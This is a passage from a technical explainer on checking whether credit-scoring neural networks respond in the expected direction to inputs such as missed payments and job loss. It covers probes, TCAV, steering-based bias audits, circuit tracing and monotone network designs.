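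Feature attributions also help with the size of an input's effect, which expected directions leave out. If a network ignores missed payments, its baseline Shapley values for them are all zero. *Null importance* (2026) explains that the meaning of a zero depends on the version of the Shapley value, so the validator has to know which one the software computes. Some versions fill in missing inputs with values typical of similar applicants instead of baseline values. Bilodeau and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that these versions can give a large attribution to an input that the model never uses.

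Attributions may help most with inputs that have no expected direction, such as the number of dependents, because the direction tests don't cover them. If the number of dependents had one of the largest attributions in many denials, the validator would have a reason to plot the network's response to it and ask the developers why its attributions were so large.

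## Probing for concepts inside a model

The tests described so far change an input, such as the number of missed payments, and check how the score responds. They don't work when the fact that matters isn't itself an input. Suppose a lender's model reads two years of bank transactions, or a letter in which an applicant explains a missed payment. Recent job loss should raise the predicted risk, but no column records it. In the transactions, it might show up as a salary that stops in March, followed by severance pay and unemployment benefits. In the letter, the applicant might write, "they let forty of us go before Christmas."

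A single missing salary deposit could just mean that payroll ran late, so changing one transaction at a time doesn't test whether job loss moves the score in the expected direction. But the model may combine several such signs into an internal representation of job loss. If a validator can find that representation, they can check whether strengthening it raises the score.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple model trained to read a concept from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. To build one for job loss, the validator needs customers whose employment status the bank knows from another source, such as a survey. The validator runs each customer's history through the credit model, leaves the model's weights alone, and records the activations at one layer. If the layer has 500 units, each customer becomes a list h of 500 numbers. The validator then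 fits a logistic regression to those numbers:

log-odds of job loss = w·h + b

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The validator scores the probe on customers left out of the fitting. Accuracy is only informative if the groups are similar in size. If 5% of customers lost their jobs, a probe that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate.

### From a probe to a directional check

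The weights w also define a direction, and moving the activations along it makes the probe more confident that the customer lost a job. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used such directions in a test called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In one example, they trained a linear classifier to separate an image network's activations for striped objects from its activations for random images. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points toward the striped group.

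For a credit model, let g be the layers after the probed one, which turn its activations into the log-odds of default. The directional derivative for applicant x is:

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

S is the rate at which the log-odds rise as the activations move slightly along v. It measures sensitivity to a combination of activations, as the gradient does for a single input. The TCAV score is the share of cases in which S is positive. Kim and colleagues calculated it within one class, such as photos of zebras. A validator should calculate it across all applicants, because the expected direction of a concept's effect applies to everyone.

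Even a random set of examples produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained their vectors, typically 500 times, against different random images and tested whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. This guards against meaningless concepts, but it is much weaker than a test for violations. If S were positive for 9,200 of 10,000 applicants, the TCAV score would be 0.92, which could easily pass. But for the other 800, slightly stronger signs of job loss would not raise the predicted risk, and would lower it wherever S was negative.

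### Control tasks

A probe can be accurate because it is good at learning, even if the network has no useful representation of the concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this problem using probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave each distinct word a random tag, so a probe could succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. The paper defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

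| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the 1,000-unit probe can learn random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. This is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

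If a few mass layoffs caused most of the job losses, a job-loss probe might just recognize the employer's name in the payroll deposits. To test for this, the validator could assign a random label to each employer, rather than each word, and see how well a probe learns those labels. A second control would shuffle the true labels among customers of the same employer, which preserves each employer's layoff rate but removes any link to the individual. If the real probe does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it is detecting the employer rather than the job loss. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used the same two controls, with positions in a chain of reasoning in place of employers. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

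### Whether the score uses the concept

A model can represent job loss without using it to score anyone. If the bank first trained the network to predict customers' next transactions, tracking employment would have helped with that task, but the layers that produce the credit score might not use it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies in which probes found features that a model did not use for its task.

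*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing the information and measuring how the model's behavior changes. For a single direction, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the formula:

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

Deleting a probe's direction, w, removes the part of the activations that lies along w and leaves the rest. In a hypothetical example, a probe detects job loss with 95% accuracy on a balanced sample. The validator deletes the probe's direction, rescores every applicant, and finds that no score has changed. This suggests that the model encodes job loss but doesn't use it, so the probe doesn't show how job loss affects the score.

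That may be right, but the same result can occur in a model that responds strongly to job loss. Suppose the layer has only two activations, a1 and a2. Within each group of customers, both have a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.8. Customers who lost their jobs average 3 higher on a1 and 1.5 higher on a2. The rest of the model is:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.3a1 + 0.6a2

If the activations are normally distributed, the best linear probe uses 2a1 − a2 and is 95% accurate. Subtracting a2 cancels variation that the two activations share, as a suppressor variable does in a regression. Raising a1 by two units and lowering a2 by one changes the log-odds by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so deleting the probe's direction changes no scores, and the directional derivative is zero for everyone. Yet customers who lost their jobs have log-odds 1.8 higher on average, or about six times the odds of default.

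After the deletion, a new probe could still detect job loss with 85% accuracy from what remains. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance doesn't prove the information is unused, because the model may also hold it elsewhere. One remedy is to keep fitting new probes and deleting what they find until no probe succeeds. But each deletion may also remove other information, such as income, and the scores could change because of that loss instead.

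### Which direction to move along

In this example, the line between the two groups' averages would have given a better answer. Moving along it, two units up on a1 and one up on a2, raises the log-odds by 1.2, although this direction is only 90% accurate as a probe. The choice of direction can even change the sign of the derivative. If the model's weight on a1 were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the derivative would be negative along the probe's direction and positive along the line between the averages.

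Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar split in three language models. They built a range of directions, from one adjusted for correlations, like the probe above, to the plain difference between averages. They measured how well each direction detected a concept and how strongly it changed the model's behavior when added to the activations (steering). For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best with directions closer to the difference between averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. TCAV uses a trained classifier's direction, so a validator would benefit from repeating the check with the difference between averages. Sadeghi and Becker did not study credit models, and they calculated their directions from a formula instead of training probes.

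Customers who lost their jobs probably also have lower balances, so the difference between their average activations and those of other customers will include the effect of low balances. The validator can reduce this effect by writing pairs of histories or letters that differ only in the job loss, then averaging the differences in activations across pairs.

Moving along the direction should also leave other concepts unchanged. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how much the model's next-word predictions changed on unrelated sentences. For a credit model, a more relevant check would be whether probes for income and existing debt give the same readings before and after the move.

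A large push along the direction can also create activations that no real applicant would produce. Barez and colleagues describe a way to stay closer to real values by copying one input's component along the direction into another input's activations. The validator could copy the component from an applicant who lost a job to one who didn't, and see whether the predicted risk rises.

### Editing one fact in the text

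A validator can also edit the letter instead of examining the activations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that includes directional expectation tests. The tester makes a change with a known expected effect and counts how often the prediction moves the wrong way, without needing to know the right answer for either version. In one test, they added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines and counted a failure if the predicted sentiment became more positive by over 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 34.6% of the time and Microsoft's 0.8%.

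For a credit model, the validator could add "I lost my job last month" to one copy of a letter and a neutral sentence of similar length to another. The neutral sentence is needed because irrelevant wording can also affect a model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues found that replacing neutral words with other neutral words changed the commercial models' predictions in 9% to 16% of cases.

The test letters should also include job losses that are old or didn't happen. The same commercial models failed on about 40% of sentences like "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." Those systems date from 2019, but a sentence like "I lost my job in 2019 and have worked steadily since" would be a sensible test for any model.

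If an edit should raise the predicted risk but lowers it, the validator has a pair of letters that anyone can read and the bank can rescore. This is much closer to the definition of a violation than a negative derivative is, because a small move along v may not correspond to any possible letter. Unlike probing, text edits don't require access to the activations, so they also work on a vendor's closed model.

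A validator who edits letters to test 20 ways of saying "I lost my job" may miss the one that the model misreads, or a letter that only implies the loss. A probe can help by finding real letters that never mention a job loss but still get a high job-loss reading. The validator can then edit those letters. Transaction histories are harder to edit because job loss affects many entries. If the validator deletes the salary deposits after March, they also have to lower every later balance and may need to add unemployment benefits.

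*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) gave a language model the same loans at different interest rates and checked the predicted outcomes against two logical rules. The predictions satisfied one rule in 99.6% of cases but the other in only 85.3%.

### Experiments on language models that judge credit

Few researchers have looked inside models that make credit decisions. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers on language models in this field, and the explanation methods it discusses include LIME, SHAP and the models' own written reasoning. Two experiments from 2026 use steering, but they test whether gender or race affects a decision when it should not.

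Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, adapted TCAV's directional derivative. They turned 1,000 German loan applicants' records into text and asked four language models whether each applicant was a good or bad credit risk. They obtained a gender direction from unrelated text, removed each profile's component along it, and steered the models from masculine to feminine in small steps. For comparison, they changed the stated gender in the text, or replaced it with a first name given almost only to girls or almost only to boys. Negative numbers in the table mean that women had a lower predicted probability of bad credit.

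| Model | Stated gender | First name | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

The first two columns are differences in percentage points. The steering column is a slope per unit of steering, so its signs are easier to compare with the other columns than its sizes are. In Llama 3.1, changing the stated gender had almost no effect, but steering revealed a dependence on gender that changing the names then confirmed. Since changing the names is also a text edit, the dependence could be detected by editing text, and changing the stated gender was too weak an edit. Fin-Llama3 is more worrying for a check on the direction of an effect, because stating the applicant's gender gave the opposite sign from the other two tests.

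Cyberey and colleagues also checked for side effects. They measured how much of the variation in predictions each of the other main variables, such as credit history or savings, explained on its own. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that steering along the gender direction had little effect on how the model used the rest of the profile.

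They suggest using the same method for concepts that *should* affect a decision, but leave this to future work. A validator would need to change their proposed rule to check whether a concept affects the decision in the expected direction. The rule requires only that the average sensitivity be large in absolute value, so a model that predicted lower risk after a job loss could pass. The average can also hide applicants for whom the effect runs the wrong way, as it can in a partial dependence plot.

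Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied mortgage decisions by Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The two Bank of England researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. Approval rates rose with credit scores, as expected, and were nearly equal for the two groups, at 27.1% for Black names and 27.3% for White names. In 22 pairs, the two applications received different decisions, but these differences nearly canceled out in the averages because 12 favored the White name and 10 favored the Black name.

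Tripathy and Buckmann then averaged the difference in activations between the paired applications and used it to steer the model. For 32 approved applicants with White names, they shifted the model's activations toward those for applicants with Black names. At the strongest setting, in some middle layers, almost all 32 approvals became denials. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect on decisions for denied applicants with Black names. In a placebo test, directions built from pairs of names within one racial group changed far fewer decisions. But in Qwen2.5, steering toward White names had the larger effect, and steering made Llama 3.1's output incoherent.

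They conclude that tests of outputs alone are insufficient, because a model can make fair decisions while holding biased information that could affect them. But the steering they applied ranged from five to 40 times the average difference that changing the name produced. The paired applications had already tested the natural difference, and it rarely changed a decision. Steering showed that the model could use the information if something amplified it, which is a reasonable security concern but doesn't establish how the model responds to the applications a bank would receive.

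### Transaction histories and tables

There is even less evidence on models that read transactions. *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (2026) relates these models' activations to features people can understand. Its data include about 44 million transactions from 50,000 customers, used to predict age, and a smaller bank dataset used to predict which customers will leave. It doesn't test whether a risk score responds to a concept in the expected direction. A bank that wanted to check this for job loss would have to build the labels, controls and steering tests itself.

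Researchers have done more probing on tabular foundation models, which are networks trained on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. A bank can give one a table of past borrowers and get predictions for new applicants without changing the model's weights. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trained probes to read the predicted category at each layer. In TabPFNv2, the probes' average accuracy across 49 datasets jumped from 0.47 to 0.78 between two neighboring layers. In TabICLv2, a simple classifier reached 0.82 near the start, compared with 0.86 for the whole model. A layer that works well for probing one model may therefore work poorly in another.

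*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) comes closer to coefficient review by training probes to recover the coefficients of the functions that TabPFN had to learn from each table. The probes worked well when the training and test examples came from the same table, but failed on new tables. TabPFN seems to represent similar coefficients differently from one table to the next. A bank that updated its table of past borrowers therefore could not assume that last quarter's probe still worked.

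The validator doesn't need a probe for inputs such as income or missed payments, since these models still take ordinary columns and the earlier direction tests work on them. The validator would have to repeat those tests whenever the bank changed the table of past borrowers, because a new table can change the predictions even though the weights stay the same.

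## Tracing the circuits that produce a score

A validator may find that a fourth missed payment lowers an applicant's predicted risk. This shows that the network ranks the applicant wrongly, but not which part of the network is responsible. Circuit analysis tries to identify that part. A circuit is a set of internal components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a behavior. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as a subgraph. If the network is drawn as a diagram of units joined by weighted connections, the circuit is the smallest part of the diagram that performs the task.

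*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into decomposition, description and validation. The analyst breaks the network into parts, proposes what each part does, and tests the proposal by interfering with the network. Ablation removes a component, usually by fixing its output at zero or at its average. Activation patching runs the network on one input but replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another input. Path patching changes the signal on a single connection to show what one route through the network contributes.

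### The unit behind the violation

The two-input network used to compare direction tests, with d missed payments and v quarters of the credit limit in use, is small enough to trace completely:

log-odds of default = −6 + 0.8d + 1.2v − ReLU(d + v − 5)

For an applicant at the limit, the log-odds are −0.8 with three missed payments and −1.0 with four. Missed payments affect the score through two paths. The direct path adds 0.8 for each one. The other path goes through the hidden unit, which has an input weight of +1 and an output weight of −1, so it subtracts 1 for each further missed payment once the unit is on. The fourth missed payment therefore changes the log-odds by 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

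A directional finding in circuit analysis takes this form, with a signed contribution for each path from an input to the score. Interventions on the hidden unit confirm it:

| Applicant at the limit | Three missed payments | Four missed payments | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network as built | 31.0% | 26.9% | −0.2 |
| Unit fixed at zero | 76.9% | 88.1% | +0.8 |
| Unit fixed at its average (0.28) | 71.5% | 84.8% | +0.8 |
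| Unit held at its value for three | 31.0% | 50.0% | +0.8 |
| Unit's output weight changed to −0.8 | 40.1% | 40.1% | 0 |

Each way of disabling the unit turns the fall into a rise of 0.8, so this one unit explains the whole violation. But the predicted risks depend heavily on what the analyst substitutes for the unit. Deleting the unit would be a poor repair, because it raises this applicant's predicted risk from 27% to 88%. A gentler repair is to change its output weight from −1 to −0.8. Predicted risk then levels off instead of falling, so no applicant in the range gains by missing a payment. The bank would still have to check the new predictions against its default data.

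Patching results often come as a recovery score, the share of the difference between two runs that the patch restores. In this example the score is hard to interpret. Patching the hidden unit's value for three missed payments into the run for four recovers 500% of the difference, and patching the direct path recovers −400%. The two add up to 100%, as they should. The scores are so large because the two paths nearly cancel, so the difference used as the divisor is small.

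### Too many paths to read

Reading the coefficients region by region would have found the same unit. Tracing is more useful in networks with too many regions to read, but those networks also have too many paths to examine one by one. In a network with three layers of 100 units, missed payments can affect the score through a million paths. If half the units in each layer are off for a particular applicant, 125,000 paths remain. The analyst has to keep the few that matter most and call those the circuit.

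There may be no single right choice of which units to blame. Suppose we split the hidden unit into ten identical copies, each with an output weight of −0.1, so that every prediction stays the same. Removing one copy leaves a slope of −0.1 for missed payments, so the violation remains. Removing any two copies ends it, so each of the 45 possible pairs is an equally good answer.

Some networks also compensate for a missing part. The standard example is a study of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Wang and colleagues gave it unfinished sentences, for instance one in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands someone a drink, and traced how it predicts "Mary" as the next word. They attributed the behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that copy information from one word position to another. Some of those heads are backups that copy the name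 when the analyst removes the main ones. An analyst who removes a component and sees little change can therefore underestimate what it normally does.

### Different data, different circuits

A bank would want to know whether the developer would find the same circuit again next month. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first released in October 2025, tested this on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model from Meta. They used three standard language tasks: the names task above, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and completing a date with a later year. For each task, they resampled the dataset 100 times and ran an automated circuit search on each version. They then measured the overlap between circuits as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

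The average overlap was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The circuits changed less with new examples from the same source (an overlap of 0.79) and with reworded prompts (0.80).

Changing the search settings had a much larger effect. On the date task in Llama, one set of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10, with only three in common. The first circuit disagreed with the full model on 19% of inputs and the second on 20%, so an analyst would have almost no reason to prefer either for its accuracy. The circuits are so small that a few borderline connections can change the overlap a lot, but a developer could still pick whichever one gave the more appealing explanation.

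Méloux and colleagues traced part of the problem to individual connections. When they measured effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the mean. Averaging over 100 inputs would make this variation manageable by reducing the standard error to about a twentieth of the mean. But the usual search methods estimate the effects from gradients, which adds more noise, and then apply a cutoff. A small change in the data can therefore move a connection near the cutoff into or out of the circuit.

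A small credit network avoids some of this. A network with 40 inputs and three layers of 100 units has 24,100 connections. Measuring each one exactly for 10,000 applicants takes about 480 million runs, but the model is small enough for a graphics card to finish them quickly. The bank therefore doesn't need the gradient shortcut, though it still needs a cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. If a finding depends on the direction of an effect, a validator should also check how often each path kept its sign, because two circuits can contain the same connection with opposite effects.

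### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

A validator looking into a violation wants to explain a model's error. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that circuits are often bad at this. They tested GPT-2 Small on a task with two possible names to choose from, and it chose the wrong one in 884 of 100,000 prompts. They then compared four circuits with the full model, replacing everything outside each circuit with average values. The circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. When a circuit failed to match an error, it chose the correct name, so it was more accurate on those prompts than the model it was supposed to explain.

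The same thing could easily happen with a credit model. Suppose a bank scores applicants with the two-input network, and d + v is above 5 for one in 2,000 of them. A circuit containing only the two direct paths would reproduce the score exactly for 99.95% of applicants. It would also be monotone, because it leaves out the unit that causes the violation.

The gap did not appear on every task. On a task about computer code, one automated circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. Errors also tend to be close calls, which are harder for any circuit to reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, some gaps on multiple-choice science questions shrank or disappeared, but the gap on the names task remained.

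They also showed that most of the missing errors can be recovered. Starting from the 26-head circuit, they added 63 attention-head outputs at particular word positions and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts. The share of errors it matched rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its match with correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of a similar kind typically reached about 29% of errors. The chosen additions also showed that some errors arose because the object in the sentence, which should be irrelevant, influenced the choice of name. Nobody would have guessed this from the correct answers. When the researchers replaced the information from that word with that from "snack", the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 newly explained cases.

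This is good evidence that tracing can find the source of a specific failure if the analyst searches for it. A developer who uses a circuit to explain a credit model should therefore report how well the circuit reproduces the known violations, separately from its accuracy on everyone else.

### Attribution graphs

In a language model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of units can be unreadable even if it is correct. Researchers therefore train a stand-in for a layer. It has many more units, called features, but only a few are active at once, and each is easier to label. For a given input, they then trace how features contribute to later features and to the output, which produces an attribution graph. For a loan applicant's letter, the graph might show a feature for "laid off" raising the predicted risk and one for "new job" lowering it.

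The graph has signed arrows, like the two paths in the small network, but it describes only one letter, so it can't show that a job loss raises the predicted risk for everyone. It is also a graph of the stand-in, which may not compute the same thing as the model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how far stand-ins can be trusted in five families of open models. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The overlap, averaged across layers, fell to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When a language model rephrased the sentence instead, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of the single-synonym cases.

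They then used neural network verifiers, which produce certificates, to bound how far a stand-in could differ from the real layer over a whole range of small changes to a sentence. The differences were substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and tended to grow in later ones. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's bounds in mind cut the maximum difference by about 90%. Even then, they could prove only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20, though more may stay in practice. The verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model at once, so these results apply to single layers.

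For a credit network with ordinary input columns, the same computing time would be better used to verify the score itself. Proving that predicted risk never falls as missed payments increase answers the validator's question without explaining the network's internals.

In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues list incompleteness as an open problem and false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. They warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly". They also argue that behavioral tests have their own blind spots and should be used alongside interpretability. In credit, the danger is that a readable partial circuit looks like a coefficient table. Nothing outside a coefficient table can reverse a sign, because the table lists every term in the regression, but a circuit leaves out most of the network.

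### Early attempts in finance

In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024), of the American card issuer Discover Financial Services, made one of the first attempts to apply circuit analysis to financial services. They asked GPT-2 Small whether short scenarios described violations of fair-lending law, which is a compliance monitoring task rather than credit scoring.

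The patching experiments used four pairs of prompts. In one prompt, James has a credit score of 600 and qualifies for $80,000, while Mary has a score of 800, the same income, and qualifies for only $40,000. In the other, a man named Joe replaces Mary. The model was supposed to answer "Yes" to gender discrimination in the first case and "No" in the second, and it did favor those answers. But the preferences were small, so there was very little behavior to explain. In the James and Mary prompt, the model considered "Yes" only 1% more likely than "No", and the strongest of the four preferences was 18%.

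Patching identified three late attention heads that pushed toward the right answer and two that pushed against it. One of the three helpful heads had been among the most harmful in an earlier test, which used different prompts and measured each head's direct effect on the answer. Both results can be correct, because a head can also affect the answer indirectly or behave differently on other prompts. But they would have given a validator opposite signs for that head's contribution. Golgoon and colleagues presented the work as a first step and left path patching and larger models for later.

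In later work on finance, Tatsat (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2025) applied methods of this kind to trading, sentiment, bias and hallucination, and said the methods were not yet widely adopted. Tripathy and Buckmann steered a model's activations in their mortgage experiments but did not trace a circuit. None of these studies followed an input such as missed payments through a model to a credit score.

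### Circuits in models that read tables

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, patched and ablated attention heads in TabPFN-2.5, a tabular foundation model, on two artificial tasks. The model had to learn a × b + c from examples in the first task and the square of the sum of 50 inputs in the second. Each layer has three heads, and the same one mattered most in both tasks. However, its effect was greatest in the first of the 18 layers on the first task and in the seventeenth on the second. A circuit found on one table might therefore not apply to another.

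Patching can recover a prediction without locating what produced it. When Gupta and colleagues swapped in a whole layer's activations from the correct run, they recovered almost 100% of the prediction at every layer. This was close to inevitable, because all the information has to pass through each layer.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, compared circuits in networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data. Banks and other firms can use these networks to fill in missing values or detect anomalies. The circuits were about 50% less modular for tables than for images, meaning that the parts handling different groups of inputs overlapped more. If credit networks behave the same way, a validator shouldn't expect to find a separate component for delinquency.

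*XNNTab* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) builds readable features into the network instead of searching for them afterwards. The network predicts from sparse features with human-readable labels, and the paper reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary neural networks. The features are still nonlinear functions of the inputs, so a positive weight on a feature labeled "payment trouble" wouldn't prove that every extra missed payment raises the score.

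### Repairing the cause or acting on the result

The argument for tracing circuits is that a validator who knows the cause of a failure can infer how the model behaves in cases nobody has tested. In the small network, an analyst can start from one failing applicant, find the hidden unit responsible, and see that risk falls with missed payments wherever d + v is above 5 and nowhere else. A list of failing applicants wouldn't give that boundary or identify the weight to change.

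*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, by researchers at Morgan Stanley, has the best evidence that this can work in larger models. They found that TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a weighted vote among similar rows at one late layer. When they made all the weights in that layer equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49. A second model, TabICLv2, compares each new row with the average row of each class. Both methods should depend on distances between values, so they predicted that replacing values with their ranks would hurt both models. Accuracy fell by 8.0 and 10.1 percentage points, but by only 0.4 in a third model, Mitra, which already converts its columns to something like ranks.

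The researchers also made repairs. Reordering the columns of a table should not affect a prediction, but it could change accuracy by up to 8 points. They located the position settings responsible and switched them off, after which certain kinds of reordering had no effect on the predictions of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, with almost no loss of accuracy. The study did not test whether predictions move in an expected direction, which is a different kind of requirement. It does show that an analyst who locates a cause can use it to make a correct prediction and a repair that barely affects accuracy.

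A former chief regulator takes the opposite view in a Risk.net column, *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*. Banks use value-at-risk models to estimate possible trading losses. When one fails, risk managers can trace the failure to a component, such as an outdated price series, and fix it. Failures in large language models can't be traced this way, so the columnist wants governance to focus on actionable outcomes instead of interpretability.

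The instability of circuits in language models supports that view. If two searches of the same model find circuits that share only three connections, a bank can't safely base an approval on either circuit. The bank can act on a violation without knowing its cause, for example by retraining the model, using it only for applicants for whom it passes, or sending the affected cases to a loan officer.

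But defaults and losses alone can mislead too. Defaults take months or years to appear, and some wrong patterns match the outcomes perfectly, as the asthma effect did in the pneumonia data. A bank that governs by outcomes therefore also has to count the model's response to changed inputs as an outcome. The direction tests already measure that response, and for a network with ordinary columns they can establish more than any published circuit has.

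Tracing is most useful to the developer after one of those tests has failed. It may lead to a repair that changes one weight and leaves most scores unchanged, while retraining could change all of them. The validator's work is the same either way, because an edited network needs the same direction tests as a retrained one, and a new certificate.

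## Building the expected directions into the model

The methods so far check a finished network for violations, so they have to be repeated after each retraining. A developer can avoid this by choosing a form of model that can't violate the expected directions, whatever weights it learns. Statisticians call such a restriction on the learned function a shape constraint.

### Penalties and guarantees

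The easiest way to steer a network toward an expected direction is to penalize violations during training. Training normally adjusts the weights to minimize a loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the observed defaults. For an input that should raise risk, the developer adds another term:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × average of max(0, −slope)²

The penalty is zero wherever the slope of the log-odds has the right sign, and λ sets how much weight it gets.

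The two-input network from the direction tests shows how a penalty can fail:

log-odds of default = −6 + 0.8d + 1.2v − ReLU(d + v − 5)

Here d is the number of missed payments, from 0 to 4, and v is the number of quarters of the credit limit in use. The slope for missed payments is −0.2 where d + v is above 5. In an evenly spread sample, 28% of the points are in that area, so the average penalty over the sample is 0.28 × 0.2², or 0.011. If the developer averages over the training records instead, and only one in 2,000 is in that area, the penalty is 0.00002, and training will barely change the weights to reduce it. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that penalties usually apply to the training data, so they enforce the direction only where there are data.

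A penalized network may have no violations, but someone still has to prove it. Liu and colleagues raised the penalty weight λ and retrained until their networks passed certification. If the form of the model guarantees the expected directions, they hold for every setting of the weights.

### Non-negative weights

The simplest way to guarantee that a network's output never falls as an input rises is to allow no negative weights and use an activation function that never falls as its input rises. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace this method back to 1993. ReLU and most other common activation functions meet the second condition.

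If an applicant has one more missed payment, each unit in the first layer multiplies that increase by a weight of zero or more, so no unit's weighted sum falls. The activation function never decreases as its input rises, so no unit's output falls either. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the log-odds cannot fall. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this as a short proof by induction.

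In that paper, the network stores an unrestricted number for each weight and squares it before use, so the developer doesn't have to correct negative weights during training. Taking the absolute value also works. The constants added in each unit can have any sign because they don't affect the slopes.

For an input that should lower risk, such as income, the developer can reverse the input's sign. Runje and Shankaranarayana handle all three cases through the first layer's weights, which are non-negative for inputs that should raise the output, non-positive for inputs that should lower it, and unrestricted for inputs with no expected direction. Weights in all later layers are non-negative.

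### The convexity problem

With ReLU, these rules exclude many functions that a lender would want. ReLU is convex, so its slope can increase but never decrease. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the ReLU of a convex function. The network can therefore produce only convex functions. The effect of each additional missed payment can grow but can't shrink, though it often does in credit data.

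Changing the last term of the two-input network to −0.8 ReLU(d + v − 5) removes its monotonicity violation. Where d + v is above 5, the slope for missed payments is now zero and the slope for utilization is 0.4. The network is now monotone in both inputs, but it isn't convex because both slopes fall when d + v passes 5.

A ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex, so it can't match all of the model's predictions. The model gives log-odds of −6 for an applicant with no missed payments and no balance, −0.4 for one with four missed payments and a fully used limit, and −2 for one halfway between them, with two missed payments and half the limit in use. A convex function can't be higher at the halfway point than the average of the two ends, which is −3.2. If such a network matched both ends, it would give the middle applicant a default probability of at most 3.9%, instead of 11.9%, however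 many units it had.

Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, prove the same limit using the square root function. Any ReLU network with non-negative weights must differ from that function by at least 1/8 somewhere between zero and one. Runje and Shankaranarayana fitted x³ between −1 and 1 and found that increasing the number of units from 2 to 32 made no significant difference.

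The restriction also affects inputs with no expected direction. For instance, the model could represent risk that is U-shaped in age, but not risk that peaks in middle age. Runje and Shankaranarayana avoid this in one design by passing such inputs through an ordinary network before the constrained layers.

The rule also excludes some monotone networks. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a monotone network can have negative weights, and the repaired network is an example.

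### Repairing the convexity problem

One solution is to use an S-shaped activation function such as the sigmoid, which bends both ways. But Sartor and colleagues explain that these functions flatten at both ends, where the gradients used in training shrink toward zero. They also keep the network's output within fixed limits, so its predictions stop changing for inputs far outside the training data.

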